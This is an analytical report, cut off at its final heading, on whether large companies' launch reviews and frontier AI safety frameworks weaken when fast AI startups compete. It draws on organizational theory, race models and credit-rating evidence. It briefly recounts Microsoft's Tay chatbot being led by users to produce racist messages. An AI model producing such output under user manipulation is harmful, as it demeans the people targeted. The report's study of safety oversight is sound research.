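# Whether Large Companies' Launch Safeguards Survive Competition from Fast-Moving AI Startups

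## What a launch review is and what it means for one to survive

A launch review is the set of checks that a product must pass inside a company before release, together with the people who run them. Large technology companies run such reviews for privacy, security, child safety, ethics and legal risk. Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, according to *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta* (Protti, 2026), written by the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for products. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) reports nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026.

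These reviews attract little notice until a rival appears. An incumbent is an established company with a large business to protect, such as Google, Microsoft or Meta. An entrant is a newer company with less to lose that takes customers from incumbents, as OpenAI did in 2022 when it released ChatGPT. Once an entrant appears, it gains users every week that an incumbent's product spends in review, so managers who want to launch have a new argument for going faster.

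A launch review survives competition if it can still change or stop a launch for the same reasons as before a rival arrived. Companies seldom abolish a review, but its forms and meetings can continue for years after they have stopped affecting launches.

### The five pieces

A launch review consists of a trigger, a standard, the time and evidence allowed, the person who decides, and a record. A company can weaken one of these and leave the rest alone. In a hypothetical case, a messaging company wants its chatbot to remember what users told it in earlier conversations and bring it up later. Teenagers will have access.

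The trigger determines which products need review. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), issued to settle privacy charges against Facebook (now Meta), contains one of the clearest written examples. It requires the company to review every new or modified product, service or practice before implementing it. Products that carry a material risk, such as those for minors or those involving health information, need a longer written report. The memory feature would qualify on both counts, since people do tell chatbots about their health. Microsoft has a general review plus an extra "Sensitive Use" review, which applies when foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Employees answer a small set of factual questions, and software uses the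 answers to assign the product's requirements. A team that describes memory as "improved personalization" may therefore have it reviewed as a minor update.

The next part of a review is the standard, which is what has to be true before the product can ship. For the chatbot, reviewers might require that it bring up a teenager's past mention of self-harm, unprompted, in fewer than one in 1,000 test conversations. Real standards are often much less exact. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, 21 of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. One of them described recommending fairness tests to engineers, who replied, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" Often there was no answer. A vague standard is also easy to loosen, because nobody can point to a number that changed. A standard that does constrain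 a product involves a tradeoff. When Microsoft tested its image generator MAI-Image-1, the team noticed that a request for "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children, even though the user had not mentioned any. The team tightened the filter and accepted that it would also block some harmless images.

A launch review also includes time for testing and requires evidence from those tests. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who work on AI ethics in industry. At the companies with mature reviews, product teams submitted risk assessments, performance and fairness measurements, and benchmark comparisons, and senior leaders sometimes challenged data that looked cherry-picked. Reviewers insisted on essential fixes before release and gave lower priority to fixes that would take longer.

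Cutting a test short weakens the standard even if nobody rewrites it. Say the chatbot's true failure rate is one in 500, twice the permitted limit. A test of 5,000 conversations would find about ten failures, but a test of 500 would have a 37% chance of finding none, in which case the feature would appear to pass. Late review has a similar effect. Ali and colleagues heard that product teams often consulted ethics staff only after training the model, which left a scramble before the deadline.

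Someone must then decide whether the product can launch. Reviewers have stop authority if they can block or delay a launch and the managers who want it cannot override them. The interview evidence suggests that reviewers often lack this power. According to research reviewed in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), product managers control most day-to-day decisions in product development. Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), a summary of the interviews by Ali and colleagues, describes ethics staff asking for a delay to fix a problem and the manager in charge declining. If the messaging company's head of youth safety wants to hold the memory feature for a month but the product's vice president can launch it anyway, the head of youth safety is only an adviser. The 2020 order gives Meta's compliance officers some protection, since the company can remove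 them only with a majority vote of an independent board committee. But the order's provision on privacy reviews does not specify who approves or rejects a product.

The record lets others check the review. Under the order, Meta must document whether each review ended in approval, conditional approval or rejection. For riskier products, it must also list the known safeguards it did not adopt and explain why. An outside assessor receives these files every quarter. With such a record, an auditor could find out two years later that staff had proposed deleting teenagers' memories after 30 days, and why the company rejected the proposal.

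If a competitor shipped a memory feature first, the messaging company could reclassify its own version as an update. It could also accept one failure in 200, cut testing from six weeks to two, give the decision to the product's vice president, or approve the launch in a chat thread and file nothing. After any one of these changes, it could still truthfully say that the feature had passed review.

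### Product reviews and frontier safety frameworks

Besides reviewing product launches, the companies that train the most capable models have a second kind of check, called a frontier safety framework. This report calls these companies large AI developers, and they include former startups such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each one requires. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the first framework dates from September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025.

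A product review covers a feature and its users, while a framework covers the model underneath and a short list of severe harms: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. The framework's rules are usually what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments, in which a model that reaches a set level of capability triggers a set response. Neither check can replace the other, since a model could pass every weapons test and still power a memory feature that harms fourteen-year-olds. Microsoft runs both, and in its filing for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* it commits to pausing development and deployment if it finds a frontier risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate.

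The five pieces also apply to frameworks, which have the same weak points. On who decides, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) describes an internal Safety Advisory Group that reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the decision. On the standard, METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting deployment also in nine. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve and judged many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. A developer that adopted all of its peers' leading practices would score 54%, three times the median. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, published in July, still found that frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear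 decision authority. The record is also thin. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that companies often rely on internal tests that third parties cannot check.

Frameworks also change quickly. METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.4. Some frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets the company relax its safeguards because of what rivals do. However, California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices align with that law and with European rules.

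### Why incumbents had the stricter reviews

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, many observers believed that Google and Meta had equal or better tools but had held them back for fear of causing offense or incurring liability, as Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty* reported two months later. Some of that fear came from experience. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 after users got it to produce racist messages. Meta pulled Galactica, an AI tool for scientific research, after three days in November 2022. Meta's chatbot Blenderbot stayed online, but people found it boring. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said, "The reason it was boring was because it was made safe."

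Money and law mattered as well. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, based on interviews with six current and former Google and Meta employees, explains that a chatbot giving one answer would take up space that Google sells to advertisers. It could also make Google more liable if the answer was harmful or plagiarized. Meta's compliance staff had to check some projects against its agreement with the Federal Trade Commission. In 2023, the commission's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* proposed a much stricter rule, which would bar Meta from releasing any new or modified product until an outside assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy program had no material gaps. One Google employee described OpenAI as having "fewer sins to pay for," and an entrant with no such history is not subject to an order like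 Meta's.

Most of these are reasons why a launch might hurt the company. They only partly overlap with reasons why it might hurt users, and the difference matters once a competitor appears. Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her, argued that Google had been slow because it lacked a business incentive strong enough to justify the risk to its reputation. She said it might now decide to take that risk because ChatGPT threatened its core business. If she was right, Google had been strict partly because it had no serious competitor, and its response to ChatGPT was the first big test of that strictness.

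Entrants argue in their own defense that public release, after some work on the predictable risks, is the only way to learn what harms a system causes in practice. This argument has some merit for small, reversible harms, but it is a poor one for the harms that frontier safety frameworks cover.

### Telling erosion from sensible revision

A review can get faster without getting worse. Some people at Google were frustrated because they felt the company kept new technology off the market for fear of bad publicity. If the products were otherwise fine, the review was focused on the wrong risk. At Meta, Protti writes, experts often spent hours gathering information and filling in standard forms before a review could begin, and software can now do much of that. Reviewing a product early can also save time and catch more problems. Several people told Ali and colleagues that reviews went better when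 they saw a product at the design stage, while it was still easy to change direction.

So speed alone cannot be the test. Erosion is a loosening of launch review that follows a rival's move and not new evidence that the risk is smaller. Four questions help to identify it:

1. Did a rival's move prompt the change?
2. Had the evidence about the risk changed?
3. Who made the decision?
4. Did the company put anything in place of what it removed?

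The question about evidence matters most. Every company has rivals, so a link to competition is easy to find and proves little by itself. But a company that has learned something new about a risk should be able to show it. Who decided also matters, because people whose bonuses depend on a launch are poor judges of whether it can wait. A real replacement can justify a change that looks bad on the other three questions.

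Meta's 2025 overhaul of its reviews is a good test case because the reviews survived in some respects but not in others. Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, based on internal documents, that the company would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, risk assessors had to approve an update before it could go out to billions of users. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire, gets an instant decision in most cases, and confirms for itself that it has met the requirements. Humans still review some projects, such as those with new risks, but human review is no longer the default.

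Competition played a part. Allyn and Bond name TikTok, OpenAI and Snap among the rivals behind a years-long push for speed, though they do not tie the change to any single launch. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, but the documents showed it was also considering automation for AI safety and youth risk, and nothing in the reporting suggests that either had become less risky. The decision is harder to classify. Protti, who runs the review program, announced the change, so the product side did not simply impose it. But the change gave product teams more say, and Meta evaluates those teams partly on how fast they launch. Meta does audit the automated decisions, and its Irish headquarters still oversees products and data in the European Union. According to Protti in March 2026, experts also double-check the AI's first pass and concentrate on novel and high-impact cases.

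This looks like a sensible revision for routine updates. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, told Allyn and Bond that automation could cut duplicated work so long as humans kept a check on it. But the change looks more like erosion when it covers youth risk and AI safety. How often the audits overturn automated approvals would settle the matter, but the company's public account doesn't include that figure.

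### What the public record leaves out

That missing figure is typical. Most of what outsiders know about launch reviews comes from leaks, lawsuits and accident inquiries, which all follow something going wrong. Interviews fill only part of the gap. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Even records required by law may stay closed. In the first report on Meta's privacy program, the assessor found that "substantial additional work is required," but most of the detail is redacted in the public versions, as MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* describes.

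Reviews that held leave less evidence, because a product that never launched harms nobody and the company has little reason to publicize it. When such cases do become public, the company is usually the source. For example, Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* relays Microsoft's claim that it declined to build and deploy certain AI applications. Totals do not help much either. Microsoft conducted about 450 Sensitive Use reviews in a year, but that number would be the same however many launches reviewers had stopped.

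A smaller bias runs in the other direction, because reviews that fail without causing visible harm also go unreported. Insiders may not notice such failures. One director told Ali and colleagues that ethical problems rarely surfaced at his company, although academics had repeatedly and publicly criticized its algorithms for racial bias.

The documented cases are therefore much better evidence of how reviews give way than of how often they do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 reviews come under pressure from a rival, and 900 hold while 100 give way. If one failure in ten becomes public, and one success in 300, the public hears of ten failures and three successes. The failure rate among those thirteen cases is 77%, compared with 10% among all 1,000 reviews.

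## Why a rival's speed weakens review: organizational theory and a simple model

Public cases are a poor guide to how often launch reviews weaken, but we can work out when they are likely to. Safety researchers and sociologists have explained how organizations drift into danger without anyone deciding to take the risk. Economists have modelled firms that take the risk deliberately, after considering the cost of caution and the customers they would lose to a rival. A launch review can weaken through drift or deliberate choice, and drift makes that choice easier.

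### Drift toward the boundary

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes everyday work as movement within three boundaries, beyond which the organization fails economically, staff face more work than they will accept, or the work becomes unsafe. Managers demand efficiency to avoid economic failure, and staff find easier ways to do their jobs to avoid overload. Both pressures push work toward the safety boundary.

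People have some freedom in how they do a job, and they keep trying small variations. Rasmussen compared these to Brownian motion, the random jostling of particles in a fluid. Two steady pressures turn the variations into movement in one direction. Safety campaigns counter this movement, but the pressures remain after the campaigns end.

A rival's launch brings the economic boundary closer. Managers can also use weekly user numbers to track how close that boundary is, but they may not learn where the safety boundary is until they have crossed it.

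Rasmussen's main example was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. Managers had moved the ship to a port whose berth required a different docking procedure. Others allowed too many passengers and overloaded trucks, which made the ship less stable. Crews were also under time pressure. Each department was saving money or time on its own part of the job without seeing how much of the safety margin the others had already used.

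The same thing could happen to the messaging company's chatbot. The policy team halves its tests because it expects the filter to catch what the tests miss. The filter team loosens the filter because it expects a gradual launch. The launch team releases the chatbot to everyone at once because it passed the policy team's tests. Each decision would be reasonable if the other two checks were still in place.

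Rasmussen blamed several disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, on this kind of migration "under the influence of pressure toward cost-effectiveness in an aggressive, competitive environment." Chernobyl doesn't fit that description well, since a Soviet power station had no commercial rivals. Production targets and deadlines can evidently cause the same drift, so when a company with a fast rival drifts, the rival is not always the cause.

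Not every skipped step counts as drift. Rasmussen noted that people almost never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by "working-according-to-rules." After an accident, investigators can nearly always find someone who broke a rule by following normal practice. An auditor who finds an unanswered question on a launch form therefore learns little unless the answer would have changed the launch.

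### How a breach becomes normal

Rasmussen's account leaves open why experienced people fail to notice where they are heading. The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered an answer in a 1996 book on the space shuttle *Challenger*. People gradually come to accept a breach of safety norms as normal because no disaster has followed it, a process she called the normalization of deviance.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, retell the case of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had openly documented damage to the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets, on earlier shuttle flights. Each flight returned safely, and NASA took this as evidence that the damage was acceptable. On the night of January 27, 1986, engineers from the contractor Morton Thiokol argued against launching the next morning because the forecast was below freezing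 and they feared the seals would fail. Managers overruled them. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

The pressure came from a launch schedule that had already slipped several times, not from a market rival. Engineers originally had to show that a flight was safe, but by 1986 the pressure had gradually shifted the burden of proof to anyone who wanted to stop a flight. A company could make the same change to its launch review without changing any tests, by letting products ship unless a reviewer can prove harm.

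Vaughan concluded that NASA's managers were competent and sincerely believed the launch was safe, rather than "amoral calculators" who knew the danger and accepted it. They mistakenly treated a run of successes as strong evidence of safety, which it seldom is when the harms are rare. Suppose a short review leaves a 10% chance of serious harm at each launch and a full review leaves 2%. A company that always uses short reviews has a 59% chance of getting through five launches without harm, compared with 90% for one that always uses full reviews. Five launches without harm are therefore weak evidence that short reviews are as safe as full ones, but a manager might easily conclude from them that the longer review was a waste of time.

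### Falling behind a target

Drift takes years, but a company can also loosen its review within weeks of a rival's launch. One possible reason is that companies judge their results against a target, such as last year's figures or a competitor's. When they fall below it, they search harder for new options and tend to accept more risk. Research on this behavior goes back to Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory describes a similar tendency in individuals, who often prefer a gamble to a certain loss.

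For example, say a company's target is 100. It expects to earn 80 if it launches a product after a full review. If it launches early, it has an even chance of earning 110 or 30, which averages only 70. A manager who cares most about reaching the target will still launch early, because earnings after a full review are certain to fall short. If the company's target is to lead the field, a rival's success can put it below target even while its profits are growing.

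Threat-rigidity theory instead suggests that an incumbent that feels threatened should become more cautious about new products, and that its leaders should control launches more closely. As Amabile and Conti (1999) summarize it, the theory defines a threat as an outside event that people expect to harm their vital interests. In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued that threatened organizations take in less information, move control up the hierarchy into fewer hands, and then fall back on whatever they already do best.

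A threat might well preserve careful review if that is what the company does best, but a company whose strongest habit is shipping features would ship more of them. Tighter control at the top could also strengthen or weaken review, since a chief executive who takes over launch decisions might enforce the safety standard or might remove the reviewers' authority to stop a launch. Fewer channels of information make an objection from the head of youth safety less likely to reach the person deciding.

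Researchers have not settled when each theory applies. George and colleagues (2006) combined prospect theory with threat rigidity to predict how organizations respond to threats to their legitimacy. Nearly two decades later, the review *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) still called for work on which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions. Staw and colleagues based threat-rigidity theory on a review of earlier studies, not on new data. Neither theory alone is a sound basis for predicting what a particular incumbent will do.

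### When cutting review pays

A rival can change a company's decision even when the company fully understands the risk. Suppose two firms are about to launch competing chatbots in a market worth 100. If they review with equal care, they split the market evenly. If only one cuts its review, it launches first and takes 80, leaving 20 for the other. The chance of serious harm is 10% after a short review and 2% after a full one. L is the cost of that harm to the firm that caused it, in lawsuits, fines and lost customers.

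Cutting review raises the firm's share from 50 to 80 if the rival does a full review, and from 20 to 50 if the rival has already cut. The gain is 30 in both cases, but cutting also raises the chance of losing L by 8 percentage points. So the firm cuts if 30 > 0.08L, and keeps full review only if L is greater than 375.

An incumbent with L = 500 keeps its full review because cutting it would cost 40 on average and gain 30. It keeps the review even when the rival cuts its own and takes most of the market. An entrant worth 100 can't lose more than that, so it cuts review, at an average cost of at most 8. This fits the pattern before ChatGPT, when the companies with the most to lose held products back.

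Now suppose the rival threatens the incumbent's core business, and the prize doubles to 200. The gain from cutting doubles to 60, and the threshold rises to 750. The incumbent's L is still 500, so it now cuts. This is erosion, because the risk has not changed. The table gives the incumbent's expected result in each situation.

| Incumbent's choice (L = 500) | Prize 100, rival reviews fully | Prize 100, rival cuts | Prize 200, rival reviews fully | Prize 200, rival cuts |
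|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 40 | 10 | 90 | 30 |
| Short review | 30 | 0 | 110 | 50 |

If both firms have an L of 500 and the prize is 200, both cut their reviews and end up with 50 each. They would have had 90 each if both had kept their full reviews. Neither can secure the 90 alone, because a firm that keeps its full review while the other cuts is left with 30.

This model also applies to Vaughan's managers, although they made no such calculation. The 8% extra risk is an estimate, and a run of clean launches can lower it. If managers come to believe that a short review carries a 4% risk, the extra risk falls to 2%, and the threshold at the original prize rises from 375 to 1,500. The incumbent would then cut its review without any new threat to its business, and everyone involved could sincerely believe that this was safe.

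The calculation also leaves out everyone except the two firms. If the harm would cost users 5,000, shortening the review adds 400 to their expected losses. The incumbent gains 20 from shortening it when the prize is higher, and the market share behind that gain comes entirely from its rival.

Speed may matter less than the example assumes. If cutting review shifted the market only to 60/40, the gain at the original prize would be 10, and any firm with an L above 125 would keep its full review. The actual value of a few weeks' lead has to be measured.

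### What the race models add

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team can choose any safety level from 0 to 1, not just a full or short review. Its capability is a random number between zero and a maximum, μ. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the team's chosen safety level. Otherwise, it causes a disaster.

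A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, the safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance rises to 80%. If there are two teams and enmity is halved (e = 0.5), both choose complete safety and the risk disappears.

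With two teams and full enmity, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the teams learn each other's capabilities. The leader then knows the size of its lead and can be only as careful as that lead allows. For launch review, this means an entrant that catches up can make an incumbent less careful without overtaking it.

Competition does not always reduce safety in this model. If capability matters enough compared with cutting corners, teams that do not know their capabilities all choose full safety. A leader who is far enough ahead can also choose full safety without losing the race. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, adding competitors can lower the risk, because only the weaker teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

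The model assumes that a disaster hits every firm equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. That could be true of the most severe harms covered by frontier safety frameworks, but it poorly describes an ordinary product failure, for which Meta might pay a large fine and its competitors nothing.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the players deploy early however large the shared catastrophe would be. This could happen because a firm that expects its rival to release an equally dangerous system next month does not escape the danger by waiting. In the chatbot example, L gives a firm a reason to keep the review only because reviewing fully lets it avoid some of the loss.

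*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models something closer to an ordinary launch decision. Two firms can each launch now, or test privately and launch later. An early launch reveals whether the product is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it is not. The private test never raises a false alarm but can miss a danger. If one firm launches first and the other follows later, the first keeps more than half of the market. The two products may also share flaws, since many AI products build on a few similar models.

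Some illustrative numbers show how the pieces interact. Suppose the private test is perfect, so there is nothing to learn from launching early. The product has an even chance of being unsafe. It earns 1 in each period if it is safe and costs the firm 1.2 if it is not, so an early launch loses 0.1 on average in the first period. Three cases follow:

- The products share all their flaws, and the first firm would keep 80% of the market. Being first is worth an extra 0.15 later, so both firms launch early, although both would do better to wait.
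- The flaws are unrelated, and the first firm would still keep 80%. Being first is worth only 0.075. Each firm launches early if it expects the other to, and waits if it expects the other to wait. Choi and colleagues call the early outcome a race driven by fear of missing out.
- The products share all their flaws, but the first firm would keep only 55%. Being first is worth 0.025, and both wait.

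Shared flaws make the race worse because a firm whose product turns out to be safe can expect its rival's to be safe too, leaving it with a competitor to beat. If the rival's product failed, the firm would have the market to itself even if it launched second.

Competition can also make firms launch too late. If private tests are weak and the products are similar, each firm may wait for the other to launch and reveal what goes wrong. Choi and colleagues calculate when each problem can arise, assuming that liability equals the profit from a safe product and that both periods count equally. If the product has a 60% chance of being unsafe, competition can make firms launch too early for their own good when the first to launch would keep more than 75% of the market. Below that share, competition can make them launch too late, although fear of missing out can still start a race. If the chance that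 the product is unsafe exceeds about 73%, neither firm launches early, with or without competition.

"Too late" means later than is best for the firms' combined profits. When the possible harm to society is large and the two periods count about equally, society does best if both firms wait. The model gives some support to the entrants' argument that public release is the way to learn, but it assumes that a company can stop the harm by withdrawing the product. A developer can't stop the harm this way after publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it.

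In the chatbot example, a large enough L is always enough to preserve the full review. Choi and colleagues are less confident in liability. A rule that gives a single firm the right incentives can still leave two competitors launching too early, so Choi and colleagues would also reduce the advantage of being first. They suggest public support for open models, and direct regulation where that is not enough.

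### Applying the theory to AI companies

Two 2026 papers use organizational theory to argue that competition is already weakening oversight at AI companies. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. It defines "ethics suppression" as oversight that formally exists but has little effect on decisions. This can happen in several ways, including less time for review, ethics teams that can only advise, and responsibility spread over so many departments that nobody clearly holds it. These are useful signs to look for in a launch review, and they match what ethics staff told Ali and colleagues in interviews.

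The paper is much weaker as evidence that competition was the cause. It included only companies with a documented controversy, internal dissent or an ethical dispute over AI, so it would have left out a company whose reviewers resisted pressure without a documented dispute. All four companies also faced strong competition, so the paper has no company under light pressure to compare them with.

Timing is also a problem, because much of the Google case concerns the firing of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Microsoft comes closest to a counterexample, since Frimpong found less visible conflict there. Frimpong counts it as evidence that even mature systems are at risk, rather than as a sign that its reviews might have held. A single researcher did all the coding from public sources and acknowledges that another might have read them differently.

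Barkett and colleagues compare AI developers with the organizations behind the *Challenger* disaster, the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. In each case they find production pressure, false assurance from past success, poor communication of safety information and weakening independent oversight, and they argue that AI developers now have all four problems at once. They chose these disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say the cases show how these problems lead to failure, but not how often.

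Their wider evidence has a similar limit. They cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in every industry it covered, from rail to healthcare. But those studies were about normalized deviance, which researchers tend to look for where they have reason to expect it.

There is even less evidence from inside AI companies. Barkett and colleagues write that the burden of proof at AI developers has shifted just as it did at NASA. But two of the four works they cite for this, the race model by Armstrong and colleagues and a 2014 book by Nick Bostrom, are not evidence of how these companies run launch meetings today. The paper has better support when it cites safety researchers who quit and said that products had taken priority.

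Barkett and colleagues concede that such departures, and the repeated rewriting of safety policies, could also be signs that organizations are learning under difficult conditions. To find out, they propose collecting every published version of the companies' safety policies and comparing the dates of changes with those of safety incidents and competitors' moves. If the companies are learning, changes should follow new safety information and make the thresholds stronger or more precise. If deviance is becoming normal, changes should follow competitive events, the language should grow more permissive, and provisions for adjusting to rivals should become more firmly established. The policies and most of the dates are already public, so researchers could run the test before a disaster happens.

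## What measurements show about competition and gatekeepers

Economists have tested how competition affects the strictness of other gatekeepers, mainly the agencies that rate bonds and the garages that check cars' exhaust. These gatekeepers record a rating or test result for every bond or car they assess. The number of competitors varies between places and years, so researchers can compare how strict the gatekeepers were when they had more or fewer competitors.

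### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay, from AAA down to D. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the business. Companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings and prefer high ones, which make borrowing cheaper. Investors want accurate ratings but don't pay for them. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied how Moody's and S&P's ratings changed as a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007.

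Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. Between the first and second halves of the 1995–2006 study period, its market share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in most of the transport industry. Becker and Milbourn could therefore compare industries where the older agencies faced a lot of new competition with those where they faced little. This comparison filters out anything that affected all industries at once and any permanent differences between them.

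Ratings rose where competition increased. When Fitch's market share rose by 14 percentage points (one standard deviation), about one firm in five moved up a notch, for example from A− to A. The ratings also became less informative. As competition went from low to high, the link between a bond's rating and its yield, the return investors demand for holding it, weakened by a third. In one version of the analysis, firms that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated investment grade when competition was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when competition was high.

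Fitch chose where to expand, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that it grew fastest in booming industries, where healthier borrowers could have raised ratings. Fitch's share was unrelated to an industry's profits or its growth in debt. Fitch also tended to rate weaker bonds, which would bias the result toward lower ratings. Accounting figures predicted defaults just as well under high competition, so defaults had not simply become harder to predict.

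Even so, the evidence for a rise in rating levels is not very strong. When Becker and Milbourn compared each firm only with itself and allowed for changes in its finances, the effect shrank to one firm in nine and was only marginally significant. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) used the same measure of competition, Fitch's share, and found no relation between it and ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries.

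The evidence on government debt is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* uses ratings from 2000 to 2016 and finds that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. DBRS appears to have been fairly lenient, so incumbents do not always become more lenient when a lenient rival grows.

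Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation is that agencies protect their reputations when they expect large future profits, and competition reduces those profits. Feedback is also slow, because agencies first rate many corporate bonds ten or even 20 years before they mature. In the chatbot model, a rival made cutting review more attractive by raising the prize. A rival can also do this by lowering L, the firm's loss from serious harm, because a firm with less future business has less to lose from a scandal.

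### Matching a rival on complex debt

The agencies' worst failures involved collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool in layers. Investors in the top layer get their money first, so an agency can rate that layer AAA even if many of the loans are risky. The agency uses a model to determine how large the AAA layer can be, based on how likely the loans are to default, both individually and together.

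Two practices could have inflated CDO ratings. In "rating shopping", each agency sticks to its standards and the bank selling the CDO picks the most favorable result. In "rating catering", an agency loosens its standards to win the business. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) compared the two explanations using 716 CDOs with detailed model inputs from both Moody's and S&P.

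Moody's and S&P's estimates of default probability for the same deals differed by 30% on average, yet the agencies nearly always awarded the same AAA rating. They closed the gap by making adjustments on top of their models. When Moody's model allowed an AAA layer 10% larger than S&P's did, S&P adjusted its own figure upward by about 7%. When S&P's assumptions were more generous, Moody's adjusted by 3.5%. The agencies did not discuss deals with each other, but a banker could tell one what the other was prepared to accept.

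Griffin and colleagues found that larger adjustments predicted later downgrades. If the agencies had adjusted for a good reason, such as information that their models left out, the deals with large adjustments should have performed well. The finding is good evidence of catering, but it comes from correlations across deals in a market where the two agencies were already competing, so it cannot show how strict either would have been alone.

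Ratings shopping probably happened too. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) finds that securities with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if banks had hidden a worse opinion from another agency. Griffin and colleagues found the reverse for CDOs, where AAA layers with two ratings did worse, and they note that the 2009 paper's data ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades. The 2009 paper also attributes downgrades to statistical models that failed to allow for an economy-wide downturn, and those models could have failed even without competition among the agencies.

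The rating agencies' internal emails help show what their staff were thinking. Dozens appear in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' hearing exhibits, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010). In August 2004, someone at S&P arranged a meeting about adjusting the criteria for one type of CDO "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals." In March 2005, another S&P employee, whom Insurance Journal (2013) identifies as the analyst Frank Parisi, wrote that a new model for rating mortgage securities could have come out months earlier if staff had not had to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share." Subprime and Alt-A are two kinds of riskier mortgage.

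Parisi's email describes an easily missed kind of erosion, in which S&P kept using its old standard, without loosening it, after staff had developed a better one. According to CNNMoney (2010), the subcommittee concluded that both agencies also kept using old models for existing securities after revising them in 2006, because they feared that downgrades would upset customers.

In other messages, staff resisted. One S&P employee warned in June 2005 that changing criteria to win a deal put the whole franchise at risk. The Center for Public Integrity reported that a Moody's analyst told a Merrill Lynch banker that the analysis should be independent of any discussion of fees. The executives rejected the inquiry's interpretation. In American Banker's *Moody's, S&P Execs Defend Their Precrisis Performance*, S&P's former president Kathleen Corbet calls the March 2005 email "certainly troubling,"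 while Raymond McDaniel of Moody's denies that analysts faced pressure to inflate ratings. The emails prove that worries about market share influenced decisions about criteria, but they don't establish how often those worries determined the outcome, because investigators selected the emails to make a case.

### Car emissions tests

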